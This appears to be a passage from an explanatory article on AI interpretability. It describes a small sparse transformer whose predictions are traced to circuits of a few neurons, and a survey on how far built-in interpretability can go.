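Sparsity elsewhere in the network can also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories as a testbed for interpretability methods. The model is sparse in its feed-forward blocks, where only 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer can be active for each token.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping a circuit of 11 neurons and setting all others to zero left the probability at about 0.93. Setting those 11 to zero instead reduced it to about 0.20. One of the neurons responds to hunger, and forcing its activity to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the original probability,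 and the median circuit size was 12.

The neurons were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of what activates each neuron, then used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that sparsity can make circuits easier to find and test, at least in a very small model, but it isn't evidence about attention weights. The circuits consist of neurons, and the attention heads kept working while the researchers switched neurons off, so the results don't show which heads carried the information about hunger to the end of the sentence.

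The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It says that current methods of building interpretability into a model, including sparse attention training, make the model's computation easier to analyse, but not completely or immediately understandable. It also warns that an analysis can identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, as the backup route in Somani's model shows. Florent Draye, who co-led the post-training study, also co-wrote the survey.

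The main limitation it lists, the need to fine-tune an already trained model, may not be permanent. The survey describes an earlier model of interacting objects that had sparse attention from the start of training, and the small addition model did too. It is not yet known whether a full language model trained this way would have simpler circuits.
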